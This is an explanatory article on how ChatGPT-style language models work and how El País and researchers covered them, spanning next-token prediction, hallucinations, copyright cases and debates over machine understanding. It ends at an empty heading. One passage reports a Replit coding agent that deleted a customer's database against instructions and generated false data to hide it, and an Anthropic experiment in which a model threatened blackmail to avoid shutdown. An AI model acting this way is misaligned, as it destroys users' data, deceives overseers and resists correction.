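# Javier Salas's coverage of ChatGPT and large language models in El País

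## Javier Salas, El País and how ChatGPT works

Javier Salas is a Spanish journalist who covers science and technology for El País, one of the largest newspapers in Spain. ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public for free on 30 November 2022. It uses a large language model, which is a neural network, a program whose behaviour in this case depends on billions of adjustable numbers. OpenAI trained the model on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write text.

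An undated profile, CASW Showcase's *Javier Salas*, describes him as deputy editor for science, health and technology, though its heading omits "deputy". The profile mentions a 2021 prize, so it dates from that year or later, but he may no longer hold the post. He has worked in El País's science and technology sections since 2014. He was also on the founding team of the newspaper Público and worked for the website of Informativos Telecinco, a television news service.

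Salas and Mariano Zafra won an AAAS Kavli Science Journalism Award in 2021 for "A room, a bar and a classroom", about how the coronavirus spreads through the air. According to CASW Showcase, they were the first Spanish journalists to receive it. Salas also has an Ortega y Gasset Award, which El País itself runs. He received the science communication award of the BBVA Foundation and CSIC, Spain's national research council, for his work with the science news team Materia.

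None of these prizes concerns ChatGPT. A search found no article on language models under Salas's byline, though he may have written some. Any chronology of his pieces or list of his comparisons would therefore be guesswork. How ChatGPT works is well known, and so is much about how El País as a whole covered it.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a long or rare word splits into several. The models behind ChatGPT have a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, each with its own number, because a neural network can only do arithmetic.

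To write, the program turns the text so far into a list of these numbers and runs them through the network, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token $i$ has the score $s_i$, its probability is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all tokens. The program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

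Take the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", and suppose for simplicity that only three continuations are possible, with invented probabilities:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.5 |
| Canberra | 0.4 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 |

The program could always choose the most likely word, but it would then answer "Sydney" every time, which is wrong. The more usual method is to draw a random number between 0 and 1. The program writes "Sydney" if the number is below 0.5, "Canberra" if it is from 0.5 to 0.9, and "Melbourne" if it is higher. A draw of 0.63 gives the right answer, "Canberra". About forty of a hundred attempts would be right, and the same question would get different answers on different occasions, which people noticed about ChatGPT early on.

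Developers can also sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises Sydney to about 0.60 and lowers Canberra slightly to 0.38 and Melbourne to 0.02. The program is more cautious in this sense, but it gives the false answer, Sydney, more often. Temperature controls how closely the output follows the model's probabilities and can't correct them if they are wrong.

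The probabilities come from the training data, the text from which the model learns. During training, a program gives the network a passage, hides what comes next, and compares the network's probabilities with the token that followed. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. If the passage continues with "Canberra" and the network gave it 0.4, the penalty is about 0.92; if the network had given it 0.8, the penalty would have been about 0.22. The program then changes all the adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

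Nothing in that procedure checks whether the passage is true. If somebody once wrote online that Australia's capital is Sydney, the same step makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney". Models still often produce true statements, because people write them more often than any particular false one, and because a model that has picked up many facts predicts text better. This tendency is weakest where the training data are sparse or often wrong. EduCaixa says in a teaching guide to language models for Spanish schools that the models have no mechanism to ensure that what they produce is true, so a sentence can sound reasonable and be false. This is why models fabricate answers, presenting false statements as fact.

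### Training from human feedback

After this first stage, a model is a poor chatbot. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. OpenAI turned such a model into ChatGPT with a second stage, training from human feedback, which adjusts the model to give the kind of answers people rate highly.

ChatGPT's fine-tuning had three steps. First, people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model trained on these by predicting the next token, as usual. Next, the model produced several answers to the same request and people ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer. The difference between two answers' scores translates into the probability that a person would prefer the first. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 1 means about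 73%. In the last step, the chatbot wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a program adjusted the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce odd answers that score well but that no person would want.

EduCaixa tells teachers that the goal in this stage is still to predict the next word, now in a dialogue. That is accurate for the sample conversations. It is less accurate for the last step, where the adjustments depend on the score of a whole answer rather than on matching a given text. This difference matters for the accuracy of answers because people can reward an answer for being true only if they can tell that it is true, and they may well rank a fluent, confident error above a clumsy correct answer.

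The guide also notes that the workers who do this training have poor pay and conditions. González-Arias and López-García (2023) found the same complaint among the recurring opinions in five Spanish newspapers during ChatGPT's first hundred days.

### Explaining it to general readers

Letras Libres (2023), a Spanish-language magazine of ideas, opened an article in its July issue by having ChatGPT explain itself, which took three or four seconds. The answer described a deep-learning model based on GPT-3, with a transformer architecture (the network design that most language models use). That was close, though at launch the model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, a successor to GPT-3. The answer also wrongly described ChatGPT as using reinforcement learning, the technique behind the final step of human feedback, to produce its response when a user types something in. Reinforcement learning changed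 the model's numbers before release. When a user types a question, those numbers stay fixed, and the program only calculates probabilities and picks tokens. A reader without technical training would have no way to spot the error, because that part of the answer reads as smoothly as the rest.

The chatbot's answer also mentioned a model that "analyses" the input and draws on its "prior knowledge of the language". Such wording is hard to avoid. *A basic vocabulary of large language models*, a Catalan article on 25 terms used to describe the technology, argues that human-like expressions skip the technical details and raise expectations too high. According to EduCaixa, people credit the program with intelligence, logical reasoning or emotions because its sentences are grammatical and natural. The more mechanical description, "It only predicts the next word", is true of how the program writes,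 but it leaves out human feedback and how much a network may have to represent about the world to predict well.

Engineers know every step of a language model's calculation, although González-Arias and López-García repeatedly found the opinion in the press that these machines are black boxes, which work without anyone knowing how. Engineers can't easily tell what the billions of numbers inside a model stand for. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), introducing the technology to Spanish readers more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, still listed doubts about the models' exact mechanisms and their real capacity to understand language.

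### What developers have added since 2022

In November 2022, ChatGPT could use only what the user typed and its training data, which ended in 2021. Web search was the first big addition. In February 2023, Lopezosa (2023) described how Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its Edge browser, its Office programs and above all its Bing search engine, which was meant to answer any query in conversation. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT its own search function.

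Search does not change the basic loop. A program fetches web pages and adds their text to the question, so the probabilities also depend on those pages. An encyclopedia entry on Canberra might raise the 0.4 in the earlier example to 0.98, while a mistaken web page might lower it. Tools work similarly. The model writes a command, such as a line of code, and another program runs it and adds the result to the text. For example, a calculator can do a sum that the model would otherwise have to complete by probability.

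The third addition changed the training. From September 2024, starting with o1, OpenAI offered models that had learned to work through a problem in steps before answering, writing out intermediate tokens, often thousands of them. The reward in training comes largely from tasks whose results a computer can check, such as whether the final number is right or the program passes its tests. For those tasks, training rewards correctness instead of human approval. An explanation from early 2023 that covers only next-token prediction and human ratings was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time but is now out of date.

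### El País in the studies of press coverage

Two academic studies give figures for El País's coverage in ChatGPT's first year, and they disagree in interesting ways.

González-Arias and López-García gathered every open-access article containing the word "ChatGPT" that five newspapers published in ChatGPT's first 100 days, from 30 November 2022 to 9 March 2023. They found 176 articles: 52 from La Voz de Galicia, 47 from El País, 44 from elDiario.es, 21 from El Mundo and 12 from infoLibre. They then marked statements of opinion by the journalists or the people they quoted, and sorted these statements into eight subjects.

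| Subject of the opinion | El País | All five newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Need for regulation and control | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| ChatGPT's limitations | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| ChatGPT's capabilities | 25.0% | 18.6% |
| Effects on the technology industry | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| The launch as an innovation | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| Effects on education | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Effects on work | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Effects on journalism | 1.0% | 2.7% |

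El País gave larger shares of its coverage to capabilities and to work than any of the other four newspapers. Across all five, the prevailing view was that ChatGPT was an extraordinary milestone that still made mistakes. The main faults people named were that it could not tell true from false, worked as a black box and did not give its sources. So the newspapers reported the central weakness of next-token prediction from the start. The largest share of the opinions, 37.6%, came from the articles' own writers, ahead of researchers and company representatives.

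To weigh the newspapers equally, the researchers used only the first 106 opinions from each, because infoLibre's 12 articles had no more than that. If El País's articles contained about as many opinions each, its column is based on roughly a dozen of its 47 articles. The column's percentages also fit a total of 96 statements better than 106. In that case, capabilities would lead limitations by 24 statements to 17, a small enough difference that a few articles could reverse it.

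The second study covers only El País. Andrés Ortega Garrido, a linguist at the University of Bergamo, wrote it as a chapter of *IA, educación y medios de comunicación*, edited by Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho and Bumbury (2024). The sample is 40 texts from November 2022 to November 2023, totalling about 40,000 words: thirty news items, six opinion articles, three interviews and an editorial. Ortega Garrido used software to compare their vocabulary with a vast collection of general Spanish from the web and find the words that El País used unusually often.

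Ortega Garrido concludes that the coverage leaned negative. Security and cybersecurity were the leading theme, followed by the threat to jobs. The law was also prominent, while the technology's advantages received less attention. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that capabilities came first. Coverage may have become more negative after March 2023. The methods also differ, since one study counts opinions and the other counts words, and "cybersecurity" can appear in an optimistic sentence.

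The samples may matter more. Ortega Garrido describes the 40 texts as practically everything El País published on ChatGPT's launch, development and consequences in that year, yet González-Arias and López-García had found 47 articles in the first 100 days. They included articles that mentioned ChatGPT only in passing, but a full year should still have produced more. The five El País articles that the chapter quotes all date from 21 to 25 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. If the other texts are concentrated around the same dates, the study reflects coverage of that crisis as much as coverage of the whole year.

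Its word counts are also low. "Digital hysteria" is listed as a distinctive phrase with only two uses, and all five uses of "retention of young talent" could come from a single article. The most revealing entry about how the newspaper explained the technology is "language model", which occurs six times in 40 texts. None of the words Ortega Garrido chose as representative refers to tokens, probability or model training. This is weak evidence because the words are a selection, but it suggests that most of these texts were about what ChatGPT might do to society and few spent long on how it works.

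Neither study discusses Salas individually. González-Arias and López-García write that their method overlooks individual opinions in favour of the general debate, and their sample excludes anything behind El País's paywall. Ortega Garrido cites five El País writers by name, but not Salas. The chapter doesn't list all 40 texts, so one of his could be among them. Its closest citation to an explainer is a piece by his colleague Kiko Llaneras on what OpenAI's artificial intelligence could do at the time.

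Other researchers have studied the coverage in relation to journalism itself. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos (2024), in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial*, examined how Spain's general press treated chatbots after ChatGPT's release. Vallés Esteve (2023), in the undergraduate dissertation *Generación automatizada de contenidos informativos*, looked at how the media reported ChatGPT's effects on journalism. Sidorenko-Bautista, Cabezas-Clavijo and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Journalism*, examined the media agenda together with social media conversation and academic output on the same subject. Journalism scholars appear to have been more interested in these effects than the newspapers were, since the topic accounted for about one in a hundred opinions in El País's first hundred days of coverage.

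## Fabricated answers, training data and copyright

No article signed by Salas on fabricated answers, training data or copyright has been found, so it is not possible to assess how he explains these subjects or to tell whether he prefers "invent", "lie" or "hallucinate". El País did cover the subject on 17 August 2025 in "Modo 'beta' global: el experimento masivo de la IA", about companies releasing unreliable AI products to everyone at once ("beta" means a test version of software). *Fuentes utilizadas* (2026), a list of sources for a video from the Spanish innovation foundation Cotec, gives no author for the article. Neither does *Global 'beta' mode* (2025), an English copy on the blog shirohardware, so the article is evidence of the newspaper's coverage but not of Salas's.

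### The cases El País reported

According to the article, judges keep finding that precedents cited in lawyers' filings do not exist. In the best-known case, Mata v. Avianca (New York, 2023), lawyers for a man suing the airline cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Legal citations are easy to fabricate convincingly because their names, courts and dates follow rigid patterns, which a model learns well. Whether a particular case exists is a single fact that may not appear in the training data.

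Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País that most users know the models can be unreliable but don't know when to trust them. The models' answers are articulate and sound confident, even when they are wrong. Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at the University of California, Berkeley, was more optimistic. He expected people to adapt to the errors and some of them to disappear. Court cases give little support to that view, since the article still described such discoveries as a daily event two years after the fine in New York.

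Some of the article's other examples are deceptions by people, such as a fake video that sent tourists to a cable car that did not exist and a synthetic voice that somebody used to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. In these cases the software produced what its user wanted, so better accuracy would not have prevented the deception.

### Errors, lies and indifference to truth

*OpenAI difundió un estudio en el que explica por qué su chatbot*, a report in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, defines hallucinations as coherent-looking answers with biased or wrong information that the training data do not support. The last condition helps distinguish repeated errors from invented ones. A model that has picked up the mistake about Sydney from the web is repeating an error that someone could trace to its source, while a made-up court decision has no such source. The user sees a confident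 false statement in both cases, but better training data would help much more with the repeated error.

Headlines often merge fabrications with other errors. Cotec's list includes an October 2025 *WIRED* headline stating that 45% of AI-generated news is inaccurate or false. The study behind it, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found that 45% of chatbots' answers about the news had at least one significant problem of any kind. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details, affected 20%, so the share with fabrications was well below 45%.

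Franganillo and Guallar (2023), in *ChatGPT escribe un poema al estilo de Lorca*, compare ChatGPT's confidence to a compulsive liar's, but add that one can't even say it lies, since it has no model of truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) took this further in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, intends to deceive and so has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

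That fits a model trained only to continue text, though perhaps less well than it first seems. For its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI tested how well the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training from human feedback, they matched closely. When the model gave an answer a probability of about 70%, for example, it was right roughly 70% of the time. After that training, the match was much worse. So the network had information about which answers were likely to be true, at least on exam questions, but the chatbot's confident tone did not convey it.

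El País's article, at least in shirohardware's English version, uses the language of lying more freely. It describes the programs as deceiving people because they can't help it, and challenges readers to ask them to stop lying. Its strongest example is a coding agent (a program that takes actions as well as writing text) from the company Replit. The agent deleted a customer's database against instructions and then generated false data, which the article calls a cover-up. This looks more like lying than an invented precedent does, because the false data concealed something the agent had just done. But false messages alone do not establish intent, since a model can also produce them by continuing a conversation plausibly. The article also describes an experiment by Anthropic, another AI company, in which a model threatened to reveal its supervisor's affair to avoid being shut down. This case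 has little to do with fabricated answers, because it was blackmail over an affair that was real within the experiment's fictional scenario.

### Why models guess

The article gives two causes for fabricated answers. The first is that even the developers do not know exactly how the programs work, which explains why the fault is hard to repair but not why it occurs. The second is that AI produces the statistical average of what it has read. This might explain bland essays, but it does not explain invented birthdays or court cases, which cannot be averaged. When a model lacks the fact, it produces one plausible candidate.

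*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives a more exact account, with one part for each stage of training. It appeared in September 2025, a few weeks after El País's article, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

The first part concerns next-token prediction. Any language model can be used to sort an equal mix of true statements and plausible false ones, by calling a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that almost never generated false statements would therefore also be a good sorter. The researchers proved that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter, minus some terms that are usually small. A model that always answers must therefore make errors where true and false statements are hard to tell apart.

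Birthdays are the simplest case, because no pattern connects a person's name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The argument draws on a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, which uses the share of things seen exactly once to estimate how much has not been seen. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

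The second part covers why the later stages of training do not fix this. The reason is how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer instead scores −1, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain.

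If a guess has probability $p$ of being right and an error carries a penalty $c$, its expected score is $p - (1-p)c$. Guessing scores better than abstaining when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$.

| Penalty for an error | Value of a guess with a 20% chance | Chance needed for guessing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Anything above 0% |
| 1 | −0.6 | More than 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | More than 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | More than 90% |

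The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining to answer. They propose changing how these tests are scored and stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, because adding a few special tests for fabricated answers would leave the others rewarding guesses.

In OpenAI's own figures, the ranking of two models depends on how errors are scored. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly better on accuracy alone, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 out of 100 and the newer one scores −4.

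Programs can therefore avoid some fabricated answers by learning to abstain. This helps less when a model is confident in a wrong answer. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, if the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 60% instead of 50%, that answer would be worth giving by the model's own estimate, even with a one-point penalty for being wrong.

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, raised a commercial objection in *The Conversation* in September 2025, arguing that users accustomed to confident replies would abandon a chatbot that often declined to answer. Developers would then have a reason to reward guessing however the tests were scored. Training from human feedback also encourages guessing, because raters like confident answers.

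### How often leading models guess in 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, based on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained or answered only in part. The firm gave the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) and the other three in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

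| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Not stated | 4% | October 2026 |

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean it got about 24 of the other 40 wrong. A less knowledgeable model that got 30 right and had a rate of 11% would give about 8 wrong answers and decline most of the rest. The rate also excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct. Applying the same formula to the SimpleQA results of the OpenAI models from 2025 gives rates of about 99% and 33%, but the two tests have different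 questions, so the figures are not directly comparable.

All four models generate text by predicting tokens, but Artificial Analysis measured rates from 4% to 59%. This supports Kalai and colleagues' view that guessing depends a good deal on what developers reward, but it does not show that scoring is the main cause, because the companies also differ in their data and methods. Artificial Analysis's overall index for the same test uses the penalty rule from the example, with one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention.

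### Whose text the models learned from

The El País article mentions copyright only briefly, as a problem readers already know about. In it, Jordan complains that creative people get no payment for the work the models absorb.

OpenAI has published the most detail about the training data for GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT's first model. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that about 60% of the training mix came from a filtered copy of much of the web. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Spanish made up less than 1% of the words. OpenAI did not publish a comparable breakdown for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

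Authors, artists, music publishers and newspapers have objected to the use of their work as training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its complaint included many examples of ChatGPT's models reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that training on public web pages is fair use, a defence in American law that allows some copying without permission. It called word-for-word reproduction a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts to produce it.

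That dispute mixes several things a company might do with a text. A model learns from a text if training on it improves the model's predictions of other text, for example because it picks up a fact, a grammatical pattern or a style. Copyright generally doesn't protect these, only the particular words. A model memorises a text if it stores the words themselves and can reproduce them closely. A company may also break the law before training starts, by downloading a pirated file.

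A model can memorise a text by giving very high probabilities to its words in order, without storing a separate copy. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will write the whole passage from its opening about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it will do so in about 60 of 100. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages covering about 42% of the first Harry Potter book at least half the time. For many less famous books, the figure was close to zero.

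Repetition probably explains much of the difference, since the web is full of copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it. Repetition also connects memorisation with fabricated answers, because a model may reproduce a passage that appears thousands of times in its training data but make up a person's birthday if it appears only once.

### Two rulings from 2025

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three American authors sued Anthropic over their books. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training the company's models on the books was fair use, and called the use "exceedingly transformative". He also accepted the company's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and destroying the originals. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and Alsup ruled that this was not fair use, even if the company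 later trained on some of them.

The ruling leaves the question of memorisation largely open. Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that the models had memorised parts of the books, but the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had software in place to block it. Alsup noted that the case would be different if such text had reached users.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, to settle the claims over pirated copies. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval on 25 September 2025 and left final approval to a later hearing. Once such a settlement is final, no appeal court reviews the fair use ruling, and other American judges are free to disagree with it.

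GEMA v. OpenAI was about ChatGPT's outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT reproduced them in large part in response to simple requests, without web search. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from all their training data. It also argued that users were responsible for the results of their requests.

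The Regional Court in Munich rejected both arguments on 11 November 2025. The court reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model must contain them. In its view, this is a reproduction under copyright law even though the text exists only as probabilities. European law allows companies to copy works to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. According to the court, that exception covers preparing the training data but not a model that keeps whole works. The judgment was not final when issued, and OpenAI said it disagreed and was considering its next steps.

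The two decisions conflict less than their headlines suggested, because the American authors did not bring the claim that GEMA won. Judges do disagree on whether a trained model can itself be a copy. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided in Getty Images v. Stability AI that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs it had learned from, since it did not store them. The German judges had evidence that ChatGPT recited lyrics, which makes their conclusion easier to defend for those nine songs than for everything in the training data.

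### The agreement between OpenAI and Prisa Media

An AI company can avoid most of these questions by licensing the text it uses. On 13 March 2024, OpenAI announced agreements with the French newspaper Le Monde and with Prisa Media, which publishes El País, Cinco Días, As and El HuffPost. According to OpenAI's *Global news partnerships*, ChatGPT would show users summaries of the publishers' news with attribution and links to the original articles, and OpenAI would also use the publishers' content to help train its models. The announcement gave no financial terms.

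The licence therefore covers uses that affect accuracy differently. When ChatGPT retrieves an article and links to it, readers can check the answer against the original. An article used as training data slightly changes the model's probabilities, and the model may later state a fact from it, garble the fact or attribute it to someone else.

The agreement was 17 months old when El País printed Jordan's complaint that the models take creative work without compensation. The copy of the article on the blog shirohardware discusses OpenAI repeatedly but does not mention the agreement. The blog changed some of the wording, so El País's own page may carry a disclosure that the copy lacks. There is no later article signed by Salas to check for one. No source shows that the agreement influenced the newspaper's reporting, and this article is critical of OpenAI. It begins by contrasting the company's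 promises of superintelligence with the everyday use of "made by ChatGPT" as an insult.

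## Scientific studies and claims that the models understand or reason

A search found no article signed by Salas on the models' abilities, including whether they understand or reason. His colleague Manuel G. Pascual, who covers technology for El País, wrote about whether chatbots can infer what people are thinking, which psychologists call theory of mind, in *¿Puede el ChatGPT entender las emociones humanas?* The Ecuadorian site Primicias appears to have taken the article from El País.

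### Tests of understanding

The study behind Pascual's article was probably *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), by Strachan and colleagues. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 the same tests as 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony and hints, but did worse at recognising social blunders. In one story, a visitor calls a friend's curtains horrible, not realising that they are new. When asked whether the visitor knew, GPT-4 tended to reply that it could not tell from the story. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it answered correctly. Llama 2 scored higher than people on this test only because it was biased towards answering that the speaker did not know.

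Primicias introduced the article by saying that, according to a new study, the chatbot can be empathetic. These tests can't show this, because they measure whether a model gives the right answer about somebody's state of mind, which it could do without feeling anything for the person.

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), by the linguists Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada, reports tests of ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3. The researchers asked each model ten times whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. The models tended to say yes, so they did worse than chance on the ungrammatical half, and they often changed their answers. The 80 people who took the same test did far better.

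Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They compared the probability that a model gave each grammatical sentence with the probability it gave the ungrammatical version, rather than asking the model to judge the sentences. The models preferred the correct sentence almost every time for most constructions. So they had learned the grammar but were bad at answering questions about it. Which result is relevant depends on whether the claim is about what a model has learned or what it tells a user.

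Leivada and colleagues then tested the comprehension of 400 people and seven models. One question was roughly, "Franck read to himself, and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. Was Franck read to?" Some models replied that it was impossible to be sure without more information, such as what John was reading. People answered 89% of the questions correctly, GPT-4 answered 83% correctly, and no other model scored above 70%.

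Leivada concluded in UABDivulga, a science magazine of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, that intelligence, reasoning and a connection between words and the real world cannot emerge as by-products of statistical inference. The data do not support a claim that strong. A test of seven models, the best of which scored six points below people, can show that those seven failed, but showing that no model of this kind could ever succeed would require a different kind of argument.

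### The stochastic parrot

The best-known argument of that sort comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". With its hidden premise written out, the argument runs:

1. Developers train the model only to predict text.
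2. Such training gives the model no link from words to the world.
3. Understanding a word requires such a link.
4. So the model does not understand the words it produces.

Whether the models understand is also hard to judge because people automatically interpret any fluent text by imagining somebody behind it who believes something and wants to communicate it. A chatbot's text would therefore seem meaningful whether or not the model understood anything. If that is right, impressive conversation is very weak evidence of understanding.

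Bender and Koller had illustrated the second premise in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to have no useful reply, because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, so the prediction has aged badly when applied to language models. The claim about meaning is largely unaffected, since the octopus might have read a great deal about bears and still not know what one is.

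Linguists in Spain took up the argument within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Un loro estocástico en la habitación china* (Letras Libres, 2023), José Luis Mendívil combined the parrot with the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to write perfect replies to Chinese messages, without understanding any of them. Mendívil called ChatGPT an extraordinarily useful tool but held that it understands nothing it writes and does not even know what a human being is.

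A linguist writing in Telos, the magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, also called the models stochastic parrots, but only for now, which implies that a better model could overturn the verdict. Searle's argument, by contrast, applies to any program, including one that never makes a mistake, so no test result could count against it. Some disputes over a new model's scores are really about whether any score could be evidence of understanding.

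The same linguist counts Noam Chomsky among the apocalyptic voices because of an article in The New York Times that invoked Hannah Arendt's "banality of evil", but notes that the accusation was about the software's lack of ethics, not its command of language. Steven Piantadosi is among the enthusiasts, having argued that language models refute Chomsky's theory that people are born with much of the structure of language. Another essay in Telos denies that the models generate natural language at all, though its author admits to starting from a particular view of what human language is. In *Entre la exaltación y el miedo*, Violeta Demonte (2024) called the models a star topic for the media.

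Much of this dispute is about people. Even if Piantadosi is right that a network can learn grammar without inborn rules, the network might not know what its words refer to. Language models might also understand text in some way that children do not, even if Chomsky is right about children. In the book edited by Almazán-López and colleagues, Ortega Garrido quotes an early El País article about a television series. The article divides ideas about thinking machines differently, into utopian and catastrophist.

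### What prediction can produce

The first premise was a fair description of GPT-3, the kind of model that Bender and colleagues had in mind. It was already incomplete for ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on human ratings, and it is even less accurate for current models, which also learn from images and from the results of running code. Searle would not have accepted that images give a model understanding, because he argued that signals from a robot's camera would only be more symbols for the man in the room to shuffle.

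A more serious objection is that the second premise does not follow from the first, because a simple training goal does not imply a simple mechanism. Evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it produced eyes. Similarly, the best way to predict text about the world may be to build some model of the world.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Emergent World Representations*, using the board game Othello. They trained a small network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. They could then read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate of about 2%. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the network switched to moves that were legal in the new position. So it was using an internal representation of the board to choose moves, not just repeating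 common sequences.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues looked for similar structure in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the network with a more readable one, in which each component tends to respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced how these components influenced one another and checked their account by altering the original model.

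One of the researchers' prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", rather than the model relying on a memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with California's, the model answered "Sacramento". Another prompt asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although the model produced one token at a time, components for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those components, the line ended in "habit" instead.

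This is strong evidence against the view that a model is a parrot that has only learned which words tend to follow which. But the researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of the examples they published are successes.

The second premise also holds in part. The model's component for Texas is connected to those for Dallas and Austin, and all of them come from text. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) responds that people often use names of things they have never encountered. Someone who has only heard Aristotle's name can still ask about him, because the name is linked to him through a chain of other speakers. If a model's words belong to the same chain, they may refer to the world in the same way. It is unclear whether a model can belong to it, since some philosophers require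 a speaker to intend to use the name as others do, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the question.

### The puzzles in Apple's study

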